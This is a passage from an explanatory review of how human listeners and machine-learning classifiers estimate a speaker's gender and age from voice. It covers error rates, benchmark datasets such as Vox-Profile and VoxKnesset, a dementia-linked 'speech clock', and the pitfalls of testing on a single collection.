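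Whispering removes pitch, and the same listeners needed about 34 milliseconds to reach 75% correct on whispered vowels. Even in practice trials with 100-millisecond vowels, they averaged 84% for whispers and 99% for voiced vowels. Women's whispers were the hardest. Listeners reached 75% on men's whispers at 29 milliseconds but did not reach it on women's even at 60.

*The Modulation Transfer Function for Speech Intelligibility* reports a filtering experiment in which listeners again mistook women for men far more often than the reverse, this time without any whispering. Harmonics appear as ripples in the spectrum, five per 1,000 Hz in a 200 Hz voice and about eight in a 120 Hz voice. Smoothing away ripples between three and seven per 1,000 Hz therefore blurs the pitch of most women's voices but spares that of most men's. After this filtering, listeners correctly identified the gender of 79%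 of speakers, and 95% of the speakers they got wrong were women. If half the speakers were women, listeners recognised about 60% of the women and 98% of the men. Removing detail specific to men's voices had no significant effect. Listeners apparently guessed "male" when the evidence for a female voice was missing, which may also explain their trouble with women's whispers.

### Laughing and crying

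Pitch also varies within a speaker, and a man's voice may go well above his speaking range when he laughs. Lavan and colleagues recorded three men and two women producing strings of short vowels, laughing at funny clips and crying over sad memories. The men averaged 140 Hz and the women 251 Hz on the vowels, but some of the men's laughs and cries went above 350 Hz.

Forty-four students judged the sex of the speaker in 75 of these recordings. They were less accurate for men's crying than for men's vowels, and less accurate still for men's laughter. They also took longer to judge men's crying and laughter than their vowels. The higher the pitch of a man's sound, the more often they answered "female". High pitch didn't reduce accuracy for women, since it only makes a woman sound more typically female, and listeners were more accurate for women's crying than for their vowels.

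A second experiment, with 43 students, replaced crying with laughter produced on request. Listeners judged men's posed laughs nearly as well as their vowels, but did clearly worse on real laughs. Lavan and colleagues conclude that the loss of control over the voice matters more than the type of sound. Accuracy stayed above 70% for most of the sounds, so listeners were still using something other than pitch. They may have used formants, but nobody could check because formants are hard to measure reliably in laughter. Five speakers is also a small sample for a claim about men and women in general.

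### Transgender, non-binary and synthetic voices

Most of these experiments used speakers whose sex, gender identity and apparent gender presumably coincided. *Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025) reviewed 45 studies from January 2020 to January 2025 in which at least one voice belonged to someone other than a cisgender man or woman, or imitated such a voice. F0 was again the strongest predictor of how feminine or masculine a voice sounded, and higher formants also made voices sound more feminine. In whispered speech, the second formant became a key predictor instead. Listeners typically rated transgender women's voices as less feminine than cisgender women's and more feminine than cisgender men's. Voice training raised transgender women's F0 and formants, and listeners then heard their voices as more feminine.

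The studies disagree about how much formants matter. In one experiment with synthetic voices designed to sound ambiguous, formants mattered more than any other cue. In another, researchers resynthesised the voices of three transmasculine speakers to track the effects of testosterone therapy, and only pitch affected whether they sounded like a man or a woman. The two results may be compatible, because a cue can sway listeners only as far as it varies in the recordings. Testosterone lowers pitch a great deal, whereas the pitch of a voice built to be ambiguous is presumably between typical male and female pitch, so listeners can learn little from it.

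Results for intonation also differ between studies. Experiments that manipulated the rise and fall of pitch found little effect on apparent gender, but a Dutch study of 251 speakers found moderate to strong correlations between intonation and ratings for transgender speakers. Those speakers may have changed their intonation and average pitch together, for example in voice training, so the correlations can't separate the effects of the two. Results for loudness were also mixed.

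Part of the disagreement comes from the questions listeners were asked. Most of the studies used a single scale from male to female or from masculine to feminine, so listeners had to place a voice that sounded like neither in the middle. Some used separate scales for masculinity and femininity, or added an "other" scale. One study found that the scale's wording changed which acoustic features predicted the ratings, while another found no difference between "male to female" and "masculine to feminine" scales. Transgender and non-binary listeners rated voices differently from cisgender listeners in some studies and similarly in others. Rosi and McGettigan also warn that the research focuses heavily on transgender women, who appear in 30 of the 45 studies, while transgender men appear in nine.

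Speakers and listeners don't always agree about a voice. In a study of Israeli transgender women, listeners' femininity ratings did not match the speakers' own answers to a questionnaire about their voices. In *Gender identity is indexed and perceived in speech*, men who described themselves as more feminine spoke with a higher pitch and more widely spread vowels. Listeners judged masculinity partly by pitch and a formant, but also by whether the pitch rose or fell, probably because of a stereotype that women speak with rising pitch.

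### How closely people guess age

Age is much harder to judge from a voice than gender. Moyse's (2014) review, *Age Estimation from Faces and Voices*, put the typical error at about ten years from a voice, compared with five from a face. In one study that tested both, young adults missed by 5.7 years from photographs, 9.7 from voices and 5.1 from videos with sound, so hearing the voice added almost nothing once they could see the face.

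Listeners judge age more accurately when the categories are broad or the speakers are children. In a 1966 experiment, listeners sorted speech into "under 35" and "over 65" with 99% accuracy. In another study, listeners' estimates were off by an average of 1.6 years for children between 2 and 9, and 9.9 years for adults between 23 and 34.

Among adult speakers, the error also grows with age. The table gives average errors in years from three studies with comparable groups of speakers, in their twenties, forties, and sixties to mid-seventies.

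| Listeners and recordings | Young speakers | Middle-aged | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, read speech (Skoog Waller and colleagues) | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Students, spontaneous speech (Skoog Waller and colleagues) | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Women's natural voices (*Vocal Age Disguise*) | 6.2 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Listeners aged 20–30 (Moyse and colleagues) | 5.1 | – | 15.2 |
| Listeners aged 65–75 (Moyse and colleagues) | 8.4 | – | 14.3 |

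The first two rows come from *Can you hear my age?* by Skoog Waller, Eriksson and Sörqvist (2015), who recorded 36 Swedish speakers. Guessing 45 for every speaker would give an average error of about 14 years. The students did somewhat better, with average errors of 10.6 years for read speech and 8.6 for spontaneous speech, where the choice of words may also have helped them.

Most of the error in listeners' age estimates comes from overestimating the ages of young adults and underestimating those of older adults. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, listeners overestimated the ages of speakers in their early twenties by about five years and underestimated those of speakers in their early sixties by about nine. When men in their early sixties deliberately tried to sound old, listeners underestimated their ages by less than three years. Skoog Waller and colleagues suggest that listeners with little evidence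 guess near the middle of the likely range, which limits the size of the worst misses. According to *Speaker Age Estimation by Musicians and Non-Musicians*, Allport and Cantril found in 1934 that guesses centred on 35 to 40, although they used only three speakers, whose average age was 38.

Guesses can correlate highly with true age even when they are pulled towards the middle. In the Polish study, the correlation for a read paragraph was 0.90 for women and 0.77 for men, but each point was an average over many listeners, which cancels out their individual scatter. The higher correlation for women fits the Icelandic measurements, in which only women's pitch changed much before 60. However, Moyse found that studies disagree on whether women's ages are easier to guess.

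Listeners use speaking speed as one cue to age. Skoog Waller and colleagues made recordings 10% faster or slower without changing the pitch. When speakers were reading aloud, faster speech made those of every age sound younger, and the effect was largest for the oldest. In spontaneous speech, slowing young speakers down did not make them sound older. In a study that Moyse describes, listeners judged smokers to be older than non-smokers of the same age.

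A listener's age seems to affect how well they judge the ages of young speakers, but not older ones. In *Evidence for an own-age bias in age estimation from voices*, Moyse, Beaufort and Brédart had 30 people in their twenties and 30 aged 65 to 75 listen to seven-second clips of speakers from the same two age groups. Both groups were equally poor at judging older voices, but the older listeners were worse at judging young ones, and guessed too high. Measured as a percentage of the speaker's age, older listeners therefore did better on their own generation, while younger listeners showed no such advantage. The effect may be specific to guessing ages. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, Vyshnevetska, Giroud and colleagues (2025) asked younger and older adults whether two recordings came from the same person, and neither group was better with voices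 of its own age.

### Stated and heard traits in Common Voice

These errors matter for software because people often check its training and test labels by ear. For *MedVoiceBias*, an experiment on medical advice, Tam and Chen (2025) took recordings of recognisably young and old speakers from Common Voice, whose donors state their own age and gender. Before choosing the recordings, they compared the stated traits in 200 randomly sampled profiles with how the speakers sounded. The two disagreed in 23% of cases (18% for age and 5% for gender).

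Listeners who routinely misjudge age by ten years would disagree with many honest donors, so the age figure doesn't mean that 18% of donors gave a false age. The rate also depends on how big a gap counts as a disagreement, and Tam and Chen give no rule for that.

Listener error is a less likely explanation for the gender figure, because listeners in the Polish study disagreed with the speaker's stated sex only about 1% of the time when they heard a whole sentence. The 5% figure is ten of 200 profiles, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 9%. Some of the difference between the studies could come from poor home recordings, from donors who clicked the wrong option or let someone else use their account, or from donors whose voices don't sound like their gender to listeners.

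A program that gave the same answers as the checkers would score 95% on gender and 82% on age against the donors' own labels. To score higher on age, a program would have to detect something the checkers missed or learn patterns specific to one dataset. Replacing the donors' stated ages with listeners' estimates would raise the program's score, but only by building the listeners' tendency to guess towards the middle into the labels.

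Tam and Chen kept only 12 speakers whose age and gender three annotators agreed on. That suits their experiment, which needed voices that clearly sounded young or old. The same set of speakers would be too easy a test of how well software guesses age, because it leaves out people whose voices mislead listeners.

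## Trained classifiers tested on labelled recordings

Listeners typically misjudge a stranger's age by about ten years. Programs trained on labelled recordings do about as well on varied speech, but researchers report errors of only three or four years for some groups of similar speakers. The better programs identify gender correctly in adult men and women about 98% of the time.

### From sound to a number

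A classifier first uses a voice activity detector to mark the stretches in which someone is talking, and discards the rest. Otherwise, in a recording that is half silence, about half of the measurements would describe the room's background sound instead of the voice.

The program then cuts the speech into frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. The mouth hardly moves in that time, so each frame holds one fairly steady sound. The program turns each frame into a list of numbers. In older systems, engineers chose what to measure, such as pitch, a dozen mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) and the speed at which each coefficient was changing. In newer systems, a neural network such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM learns its own numbers. It first trains on many thousands of hours of unlabelled speech by learning to fill in hidden parts of each recording.

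Next comes an average over time. If the speech has T frames and h_t is the list of numbers for frame t, the average is

x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Averaging turns a three-second clip and a thirty-second clip each into one list of the same length. It also discards the order of the frames, but this loses less than it seems to, because the network has already mixed information from the rest of the clip into each frame's list.

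The simplest last step for age is the weighted sum described earlier, plus a constant:

age = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training means searching for the weights w and the constant b that bring the guesses as close as possible to the labelled ages. An invented program for women might use only F0 in hertz and speaking rate in syllables a second, with weights of −0.5 and −20 and a constant of 215. For a woman who speaks at 200 Hz and 4 syllables a second, the formula gives −100 − 80 + 215, or 35 years. For a woman at 190 Hz and 3.5 syllables a second, it gives 50. Real systems use the same kind of formula with about a thousand unnamed numbers in place of F0 and speaking rate.

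For gender, a second set of weights gives a score s, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

### Several utterances from one speaker

Guesses get better when the program has several clips of the same person and averages its answers. One part of the error changes from clip to clip, because a person may be tired in one clip and excited in the next. Another part belongs to the speaker, who may always sound younger than she is. If the speaker's part has a standard deviation of S and the clip's part has one of U, the error of an average over n clips has a standard deviation of

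√(S² + U²/n)

With S at 6 years and U at 8, the formula gives 10 years for one clip, 7.2 for four and 6.3 for sixteen. Adding more clips cannot bring the figure below 6. The formula also assumes that the clips are independent, so its result is too low if they all come from one phone call made while the speaker had a cold.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues averaged the estimated ages across each speaker's utterances in their podcast corpus, with about 78 usable utterances per speaker in one of its two collections and 333 in the other. Averaging over that many should remove nearly all the variation between clips. Human judges still agreed with the model's age label only 64% of the time, so the remaining disagreement must come mostly from consistent errors by the model, the judges or both.

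### Seven groups of callers

*Comparison of Four Approaches to Age and Gender Recognition for Telephone Applications*, by Metze, Ajmera and colleagues, describes a 2007 contest in which four teams of German researchers tried to guess callers' age and gender from telephone speech. Deutsche Telekom and Siemens paid for the contest because they wanted automated phone lines to adapt to the caller, for instance by playing different advertisements to children and adults in the queue.

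The recordings came from German speakers who had phoned in, stated their age and gender, and read out numbers, words and sentences. The teams had to sort the speakers into seven groups: children up to 13, and males and females aged 14 to 19, 20 to 64, and 65 or over. They had about 80 speakers per group for training, and the organisers tested them on about 20 others. Each team got the unlabelled test recordings at the end and had one week to send back its guesses. Random guessing would have been right about 14% of the time.

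| Method | All recordings | Short utterances | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven speech recognisers, one per group | 54% | 45% | 61% |
| Statistics of MFCCs, frame by frame | 42% | 38% | 45% |
| Pitch, jitter, shimmer and noise | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Fit of a smooth curve to the spectrum | 27% | 23% | 31% |
| Human listeners | 55% | 51% | 60% |

The winning program ran seven speech recognisers side by side, each trained on one group of speakers, and chose the group whose recogniser fitted the recording best. Each recogniser had also learned which speech sounds tend to follow which. Metze and colleagues suspect that this is why the program lost so much accuracy on short utterances, which contain few such sequences. The MFCC program classified every voiced frame separately and combined the results by voting. The program that used only the fit of a curve could not distinguish teenagers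 from adults at all, so its team merged those groups.

The listeners were 30 members of the research teams wearing headphones. The best program matched their accuracy, but the listeners had higher recall, at 69% against 55%. Most confusions were between neighbouring age groups. This kind of scoring counts all errors equally, so mistaking a 19-year-old woman for a 20-year-old lowered a program's score as much as mistaking her for a pensioner.

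In a second set of recordings, 660 people talked freely on the phone about their favourite dish. Listeners marked each recording in which the content had helped them guess the caller's age or gender. They marked 96% of these recordings, compared with 1% of the read ones, so read speech tests the voice rather than what speakers reveal about themselves.

### From the 2010 challenge to neural networks

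The 2010 Interspeech contest used aGender, a collection of telephone speech made for age classification, with four age groups: child, youth, adult and senior. The winners fed a large set of hand-crafted measurements into a combination of statistical classifiers. *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* (Burkhardt, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning system's average recall on the test set was 52% for age, where guessing would give 25%, and 83% for the three classes of child, female and male.

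Researchers then moved to speaker embeddings, starting with i-vectors, which summarise how a recording differs from average speech. One i-vector system had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 4.7 years on phone calls. Hechmi and colleagues later compared i-vectors with neural networks and reported an MAE of 9.4 years on celebrity interviews. The larger error does not necessarily mean a worse system, because the phone calls came mainly from young adults, and guesses are less likely to be far off when speakers are close in age. Burkhardt and colleagues complain that earlier studies used different datasets, splits and measures, so their results could not be compared.

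To make results comparable, they prepared fixed training and test lists for four public collections and trained one model on all of them. They started from a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on about 60,000 hours of read speech and 2,300 hours of phone calls. They averaged the output of its last layer over time, as in the formula above, and added two small output networks. One estimates age as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 100 years. The other gives scores for child, female and male, and the model picks the category with the highest score.

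The mean absolute error for age was between 7.1 and 10.8 years, depending on the collection, and speakers were correctly classified as women, men or children at least 91.1% of the time. Thirteen years after the 2010 contest, a network with 317 million parameters raised average recall on the contest's test set by only nine percentage points for age (from 52% to 61%) and four for gender (from 83% to 87%). The gender score looks low because the classes include children, whose pitch and resonances are much closer to women's than women's are to men's.

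Recognising gender also takes fewer network layers than estimating age. Burkhardt and colleagues removed layers from the top of the network and retrained it. One of the 24 transformer layers, which mix information across the clip, was enough for gender. Age results were clearly worse with fewer than six layers and hardly better with more. This fits the acoustic evidence, since pitch alone separates most men from most women, but no single measurement does the same for age. Training one model on both tasks instead of a separate model for each made almost no difference to either result.

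### Vox-Profile and its use as a labelling tool

In 2025, Feng and colleagues released *Vox-Profile*, a benchmark with trained models for many speaker traits. Its age and sex model is built on WavLM. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) cites the model's accuracy as 97.7% for sex and 67.6% for age, with only three age groups: 18 to 29, 30 to 59, and 60 or over.

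A program that always answered "30 to 59" could match that figure if enough of the speakers were in that group, so the macro-F1 score, which was 0.62, is a better guide. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of a program's answers for a class that are right), and macro-F1 averages it over the classes. With three groups, a program that always gives the same answer cannot score above 0.33, so the model is getting information about age from the recordings, though it still misclassifies one speaker in three.

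Hallur and colleagues used the model's guesses as data for more than 4,000 hours of English conversation, because the recordings came without the speakers' age or sex. They found a median F0 of 122 Hz for speakers the model had labelled male and 201 Hz for those it had labelled female. A random speaker from the male group had a lower pitch than a random speaker from the female group about 98% of the time. This separation is suspiciously clean, because if the model relies on pitch, it will put low-voiced women in the male group and make the two groups look further apart than men and women really are.

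The age groups that the model assigned accounted for less than 1% of the variation in mean pitch (F0) and 1.6% of the variation in speech rate. Pooling men and women may hide part of the fall in women's pitch with age, but the model evidently does more than measure how low or how slowly people speak.

Labelling two groups of people with different models can also make the groups look different. In the podcast corpus of Tsaprazlis and colleagues, the 2023 model of Burkhardt and colleagues labelled one collection and *Vox-Profile* labelled the other. In the first collection, 16% of speakers were labelled as under 30, compared with 36% in the second. The podcasts may attract speakers of different ages, or one model may give lower age estimates than the other, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

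### Small errors in uniform groups

News coverage in September 2026 described a "voice age" model that estimated age from a standard 30-second recording with a mean absolute error of 3.95 years for women and 4.41 for men. Both figures are less than half the typical error of human listeners, but they are less impressive if the speakers were close in age.

*HPP-Voice* (2025) describes a comparable collection of 7,188 recordings from 6,760 adults in a health study, made in a laboratory as they counted aloud for 30 seconds. The women's average age was 52.4 years (standard deviation 10.7) and the men's was 52.6 (standard deviation 9.9). If ages follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would give a mean absolute error (MAE) of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is 8.5 years for these women and 7.9 for the men. An MAE of about four years would be roughly half that baseline. Because everyone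 says the same words, a model can use only sound and timing, but the recordings lack the variety of real phone calls.

An even smaller error can mean less if the speakers are close in age. *Quantifying healthy aging in older veterans* estimated the ages of much older speakers, using interviews with 2,447 American male veterans of the Second World War, after software had separated each veteran's voice from the interviewer's. The MAE was 3.3 years, and 78.5% of the estimates were within five years. However, the men were 86 on average, and their age range was limited because all had been of military age during the same war. If their ages had a standard deviation of five years, always guessing 86 would have given an MAE of 4.0 years, with 68% of guesses within five years.

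### What a test on the same collection measures

The results above come mainly from training and testing on the same kind of recording. The fairest tests use different speakers for training and testing. Otherwise a network could learn that a particular voice belongs to a 54-year-old and repeat that answer in the test. The test would then measure speaker recognition, and the network would score much worse on strangers. The 2007 contest used separate speakers, as did Burkhardt and colleagues, who also took at most 20 clips per person from the celebrity interviews, which average 220 per person, so that the most recorded people would not dominate.

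A test set can have many clips but few speakers. The one from Timit, a collection of read American English, has 380 clips from only 38 people. If individual errors have a standard deviation of six years, the MAE for 38 people is uncertain by about one year either way, so the difference between an MAE of 7 years and one of 8 could easily be due to chance.

Age labels also contain errors. Common Voice donors give their age only by decade, and Burkhardt and colleagues use the midpoint, so everyone in their twenties counts as 25. If true ages are spread evenly within each decade, a program that predicted every speaker's exact age would still show an MAE of 2.5 years.

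Even with perfect labels, age estimates tend to cluster near the average of the training set, as human guesses do. This results from training to minimise squared error. When a voice gives only weak evidence of age, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is close to the average, because a guess of 80 produces a very large squared error if the speaker is 50. In a linear regression, the estimates rise on average by only R² years for each year of true age. If the average age is 40 and R² is 0.5, 70-year-olds get an average estimate of 55 and 20-year-olds get 30. The overall MAE can therefore look decent even when the errors are large for the young and the old, the people for whom age matters most.

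Burkhardt and colleagues used a training target that works against this crowding, the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2·cov(g, a) / (var(g) + var(a) + (mean(g) − mean(a))²)

Here g stands for the guesses and a for the true ages. Guesses that are all too high or too bunched together don't lower the ordinary correlation, but the denominator here makes both lower the CCC. In the table of invented speakers near the start, Program B has a correlation of 1.00 but a CCC of only 0.31, while Program A has a correlation of 0.87 and a CCC of 0.86.

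A program trained and tested on one collection can also score well by learning features of that collection, because the microphones, phone lines, instructions and mix of ages are the same in training and testing. Burkhardt and colleagues trained a model only on the aGender phone calls and tested it on the other three collections. Compared with the model trained on all four, its MAE for age was about one year higher on Common Voice and four to five years higher on Timit and the celebrity interviews. Checking whether the estimate rises by ten years when a person gets ten years older requires repeated recordings of the same person over time, such as those in *VoxKnesset*.

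### The speech clock

Some researchers are interested mainly in the error of an age estimate. In *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate age from the speech of 2,928 Spanish speakers in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Of these, 1,504 were cognitively healthy, 1,068 had Alzheimer's disease, 332 had forms of frontotemporal dementia and 24 had mild cognitive impairment.

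The "age gap" is the estimated age minus the true age, so a 60-year-old whose age the model estimates as 68 from speech has a gap of +8 years. Dolan (2026) explains in *Just a few minutes of speech may offer a window* that researchers usually read a positive gap as a sign of faster ageing and a negative one as a sign of slower ageing. Age can be estimated similarly from brain scans and from chemical changes to DNA, but a recording is much cheaper.

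The model uses wording as well as sound. Hernandez and colleagues extracted measurements from recordings and transcripts and grouped them into seven categories. Two describe sound, covering pitch and speech timing, such as pauses and speed. The others cover how much people said, which kinds of words they used, how emotional the content was, and how concrete and precise the words were ("poodle" is more precise than "animal"). The amount of speech and its timing mattered most, so a reserved person could get a different estimate from a talkative person of the same age with an identical voice.

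The patients had larger gaps than the healthy participants. Depending on the patient group, a randomly chosen patient had a larger gap than a randomly chosen healthy participant about 67% to 88% of the time. People with the language-dominant forms of frontotemporal dementia had the largest gaps. Those diseases directly impair speech, which suggests that the gap partly measures a language disorder rather than ageing in general.

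Larger gaps were also associated with poorer memory, with older-looking brains on scans (correlations of 0.42 to 0.53) and, more weakly, with DNA-based estimates of ageing (about 0.2). Among people with Alzheimer's disease, larger gaps had a correlation of 0.18 with levels of p-Tau217, a blood marker of the disease, but healthy participants showed no such link. In both groups, larger gaps were associated with harder social conditions over a lifetime.

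The clock does not estimate age very accurately. Its MAE was 9.04 years, and its root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 11.05 years. The average ages and spreads that Hernandez and colleagues list for each group imply a standard deviation of 10.9 years across all participants. Always guessing the average age, 65, would therefore give a root mean squared error of 10.9 years, slightly better than the clock's.

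Hernandez and colleagues nevertheless report an R² of 0.44. With this error, that would require the ages to have a standard deviation of about 14.8 years. The most likely explanation is that they computed the scores on a different mix of ages. They mention data augmentation, which usually means adding altered or artificial examples to the training data and may have widened the spread of ages. With ages that varied this much, always guessing the average would give an MAE of nearly 12 years, so 9.04 would be a real improvement.

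Because estimates crowd towards the average, healthy young people get positive age gaps and healthy old people get negative ones. The usual remedy is to measure how the average estimate changes with true age and subtract that trend from each person's gap. After bias correction, the correlation between estimated and true age in this sample rose from 0.44 to 0.74. If the correction used each person's true age, as it normally does, the rise doesn't mean that speech reveals more about age, because the corrected estimates depend partly on true age.

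Crowding alone cannot explain the patients' larger gaps. People with Alzheimer's disease were 71 on average and the healthy participants 61, so crowding would have given the patients smaller gaps. The age difference also raises a worse problem. If the model trained on patients and healthy people together, as the description of the cohort suggests, it could learn to associate signs of dementia in speech with a higher age because the patients in the sample were older. It would then add years to anyone who spoke like a patient. The gap would still distinguish the groups, but it would reflect dementia mislabelled as older age.

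Hernandez and colleagues repeated the comparison without augmented data, and again leaving out one country at a time. The differences between patients and healthy people stayed about the same size, which makes other explanations less likely. Leaving out a country matters because healthy people made up 69% of the Mexican participants and 36% of the Colombian ones, so a model could otherwise have scored better by using signs of where a recording was made. According to Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging*, the clock still needs tests over time and in other languages.

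Comparing a speaker's estimated age with their actual age turns the estimate into health information. Anyone with a recording and the speaker's date of birth can calculate this age gap, including a bank or insurer that records calls. The calculation requires no medical purpose or device, and the customer would have no reason to suspect it.

The result would also be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers have dementia and the gap separates them from the rest as well as it did in the weakest comparison above. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their averages would flag about 31 of the 50 callers with dementia and about 363 of the 950 without it.

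## Tests on new recordings, other groups of speakers and the same speaker years later

A classifier in use has to handle people, phones and rooms that were missing from its training data, and some of those people come back for years. The Hebrew collection *VoxKnesset* can be used to test both problems. Yanir Marmor and colleagues built it from official recordings of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, from 2009 to 2025. It holds 2,307 hours of speech by 393 members aged 28 to 81, with birth years and genders taken from parliamentary records. Half the members have recordings spanning less than 3.4 years, but 47 have recordings spanning more than ten, and the longest span is 15 years.

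### Training on three collections and testing on a fourth

Marmor and colleagues used three networks to turn ten-second segments into embeddings, fitted a weighted sum on 314 members and tested it on the other 79. With WavLM-Large, the best of the three, the program got gender right 99.9% of the time. Always answering "male" would have been right 86% of the time, because most of the recordings are of men. The 79 test speakers must have included few women, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program works for women with unusual voices.

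The same embeddings contain other personal information. Predictions of religion (94.8% accurate) and birthplace (84.9%) were about as accurate overall as always guessing the largest group. However, 75% of the Muslim members and 78% of those from the former Soviet Union were still identified correctly, presumably by their accents.

For age, Marmor and colleagues added three collections: Timit, the interviews in AgeVoxCeleb, and HPP-Voice, in which Hebrew speakers count aloud. They first trained and tested on different speakers from the same collection, then trained on three collections and tested on the one left out. Errors are mean absolute errors (MAE) in years.

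| Test collection | Ages | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timit | 21–76 | 4.6 | 14.2 |
| *VoxKnesset* | 28–81 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| AgeVoxCeleb | 5–95 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

HPP-Voice's errors were between 4.6 and 7.3 years in the first kind of test. Timit has the smallest error in one column and the largest in the other, probably because most of its speakers are young adults. A program trained on Timit can guess around 30 and rarely be far off. The other collections contain many older people, so a program trained only on those will tend to guess too high for Timit's speakers. On Timit, R² fell from 0.43 to −2.52, which means the squared errors were three and a half times as large as if the program had given everyone the average Timit age.

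The choice of test speakers also affects the measured error. Burkhardt and colleagues left many speakers in their twenties out of their Timit test to balance the ages, and their error on that test was at least 7.1 years, even though their training data included Timit.

When Burkhardt and colleagues trained their program only on phone calls, it underestimated ages in the other collections. Its accuracy on gender also fell, by only one percentage point on Common Voice but by more than ten on Timit and on the celebrity interviews. Most of the gender errors were on women's voices, and the program may have taken some of the women for children, since "child" was one of the three possible answers. So the near-perfect gender scores also depend on the training recordings, though less than the age scores do.

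Marmor and colleagues conclude that the age signal carries over between languages, because the error on the Knesset recordings grew by only 1.3 years when they left those recordings out of training. But the training data still included 7,029 Hebrew speakers from HPP-Voice. Timit is in English, like much of AgeVoxCeleb, yet the result on it was very poor. A mismatch in ages seems to hurt accuracy more than a change of language, but a clean test of language would need speakers of the same ages, recorded in the same way, in each language.

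### The same people fifteen years apart

To see whether the estimates rise as a person gets older, Marmor and colleagues applied the program they had trained on many members' ages to each member's earliest and later recordings and compared the estimates. The estimates rose by one or two years and then levelled off, however much time had passed.

This is partly because the program's estimates crowd towards the average. The program reached an R² of 0.42 on the Knesset recordings, so its estimates should rise by about 0.42 years for each year of true age, or six years over a gap of 14. The actual rise was at most a third of that.

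The rest probably comes from how the program was trained. It learned from people of different ages, so it picked up whatever distinguishes 70-year-olds from 40-year-olds in this parliament. Part of that difference is ageing, and part is that the two groups grew up in different decades and acquired different accents and ways of speaking, which most people keep. A member who sounded in 2010 like someone born in 1950 will still sound that way in 2024.

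Marmor and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate the time between two recordings of the same member. When the true gap was 14 years, it estimated about 8.5 years from WavLM-Large embeddings and about 10 from Wav2Vec2-XLSR embeddings. With ECAPA-TDNN embeddings, the estimates hardly rose as the true gap grew. This makes sense because ECAPA-TDNN is trained to recognise speakers, and ignoring anything that changes in a person's voice helps with that.

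The improvement may not all be due to ageing. Marmor and colleagues say that the recording conditions probably changed over the 16 years, and a network could estimate the gap between two recordings partly from the microphones. One check would be to run the network on the pauses between speeches. There were also few long gaps to learn from. If the 79 test members are typical, only nine or ten of them have recordings that span more than ten years.

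The members' voices changed. The strongest speaker-recognition system had an equal error rate of 2.15% on recordings from the same year and 4.58% after 15 years. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false matches are as common as false rejections. Typical age estimators miss most of this change in the voice, so someone who took a "voice age" test every year would learn little about their own ageing.

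### Phone lines, noise, short clips and moods

A recording with 8,000 samples a second cannot capture frequencies above 4,000 Hz, and traditional telephone networks carry only about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Cartei and colleagues measured an average fourth formant of 3,509 Hz in men and 4,090 Hz in women, so a phone line removes most of this formant and also weakens F0.

Compression then removes more detail. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports its effect on a related task, recognising who is speaking. Averaged over 12 networks, the equal error rate rose from 10.8% on clean recordings to 11.7% with G.711, a standard format for phone calls, and 12.7% with GSM, the format of early mobile phones. For older speakers, it rose from 13.0% on clean recordings to 14.3% with GSM. The error rate varied much more between networks than between formats.

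These figures don't show how many years compression adds to an age error. Burkhardt and colleagues trained on phone calls and tested on better recordings, but the speakers and tasks also differed. Isolating the effect of the phone line would require sending the same recordings through several phone formats and comparing the estimates.

Any program that estimates age from how noisy the voice is should give higher ages when there is background noise. Suppose a speaker has a harmonics-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels, about average for a healthy voice, and a fan is 15 decibels quieter than the voice. The noise in the voice has 0.4% of the energy of the harmonics, and the fan adds another 3.2%. This lowers the measured ratio to 14.5 decibels, although the voice itself has not changed. Neural networks trained on noisy speech can learn to ignore some of the background noise. Burkhardt and colleagues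 chose their starting network partly for that reason, but they did not measure the age error at different levels of noise.

Short clips are a problem mainly for estimating age. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Vox-Profile*, excluded clips under three seconds from their benchmark because they considered reliable estimates impossible. On clips of three seconds or longer, their best model identified sex correctly 98.0% of the time and age band 69.5% of the time, with only three bands. Accuracy for sex may drop only slightly on shorter clips, since Smith's listeners did well with about a hundredth of a second of a vowel. The winning program in the 2007 telephone contest, which estimated age and gender together, lost much of its accuracy on short utterances.

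Burkhardt and colleagues' model was less accurate on emotional speech. They tested the finished model on a German collection of sentences that actors spoke in different moods. On the neutral sentences, the MAE for age was 5.9 years and every gender prediction was correct. On the whole collection, the MAE was 8.4 years and average recall for gender was 96%. Results for callers to a complaints line would presumably be closer to those for the whole collection.

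Smokers sound older to listeners, and people with dementia had larger age gaps on the speech clock, but it is less clear how much smoking or illness adds to an ordinary program's estimate. *VoxKnesset* is labeled for age, gender, origin and religion, and *Vox-Profile* for traits such as accent and emotion, so neither benchmark can be used to measure how many years a program adds to its estimate for a heavy smoker or someone with a cold. HPP-Voice includes clinical data, so it would be a good place to look for these effects.

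### Children and old people

In *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the output of single layers of wav2vec 2.0 to identify children's ages in whole years. On CMU Kids, which contains recordings of American children aged 6 to 11 reading sentences, the best version was right about age 97.1% of the time and about gender 98.2% of the time. On PFSTAR, with British children aged 4 to 14, the best results were 86.1% for age and 95.0% for gender.

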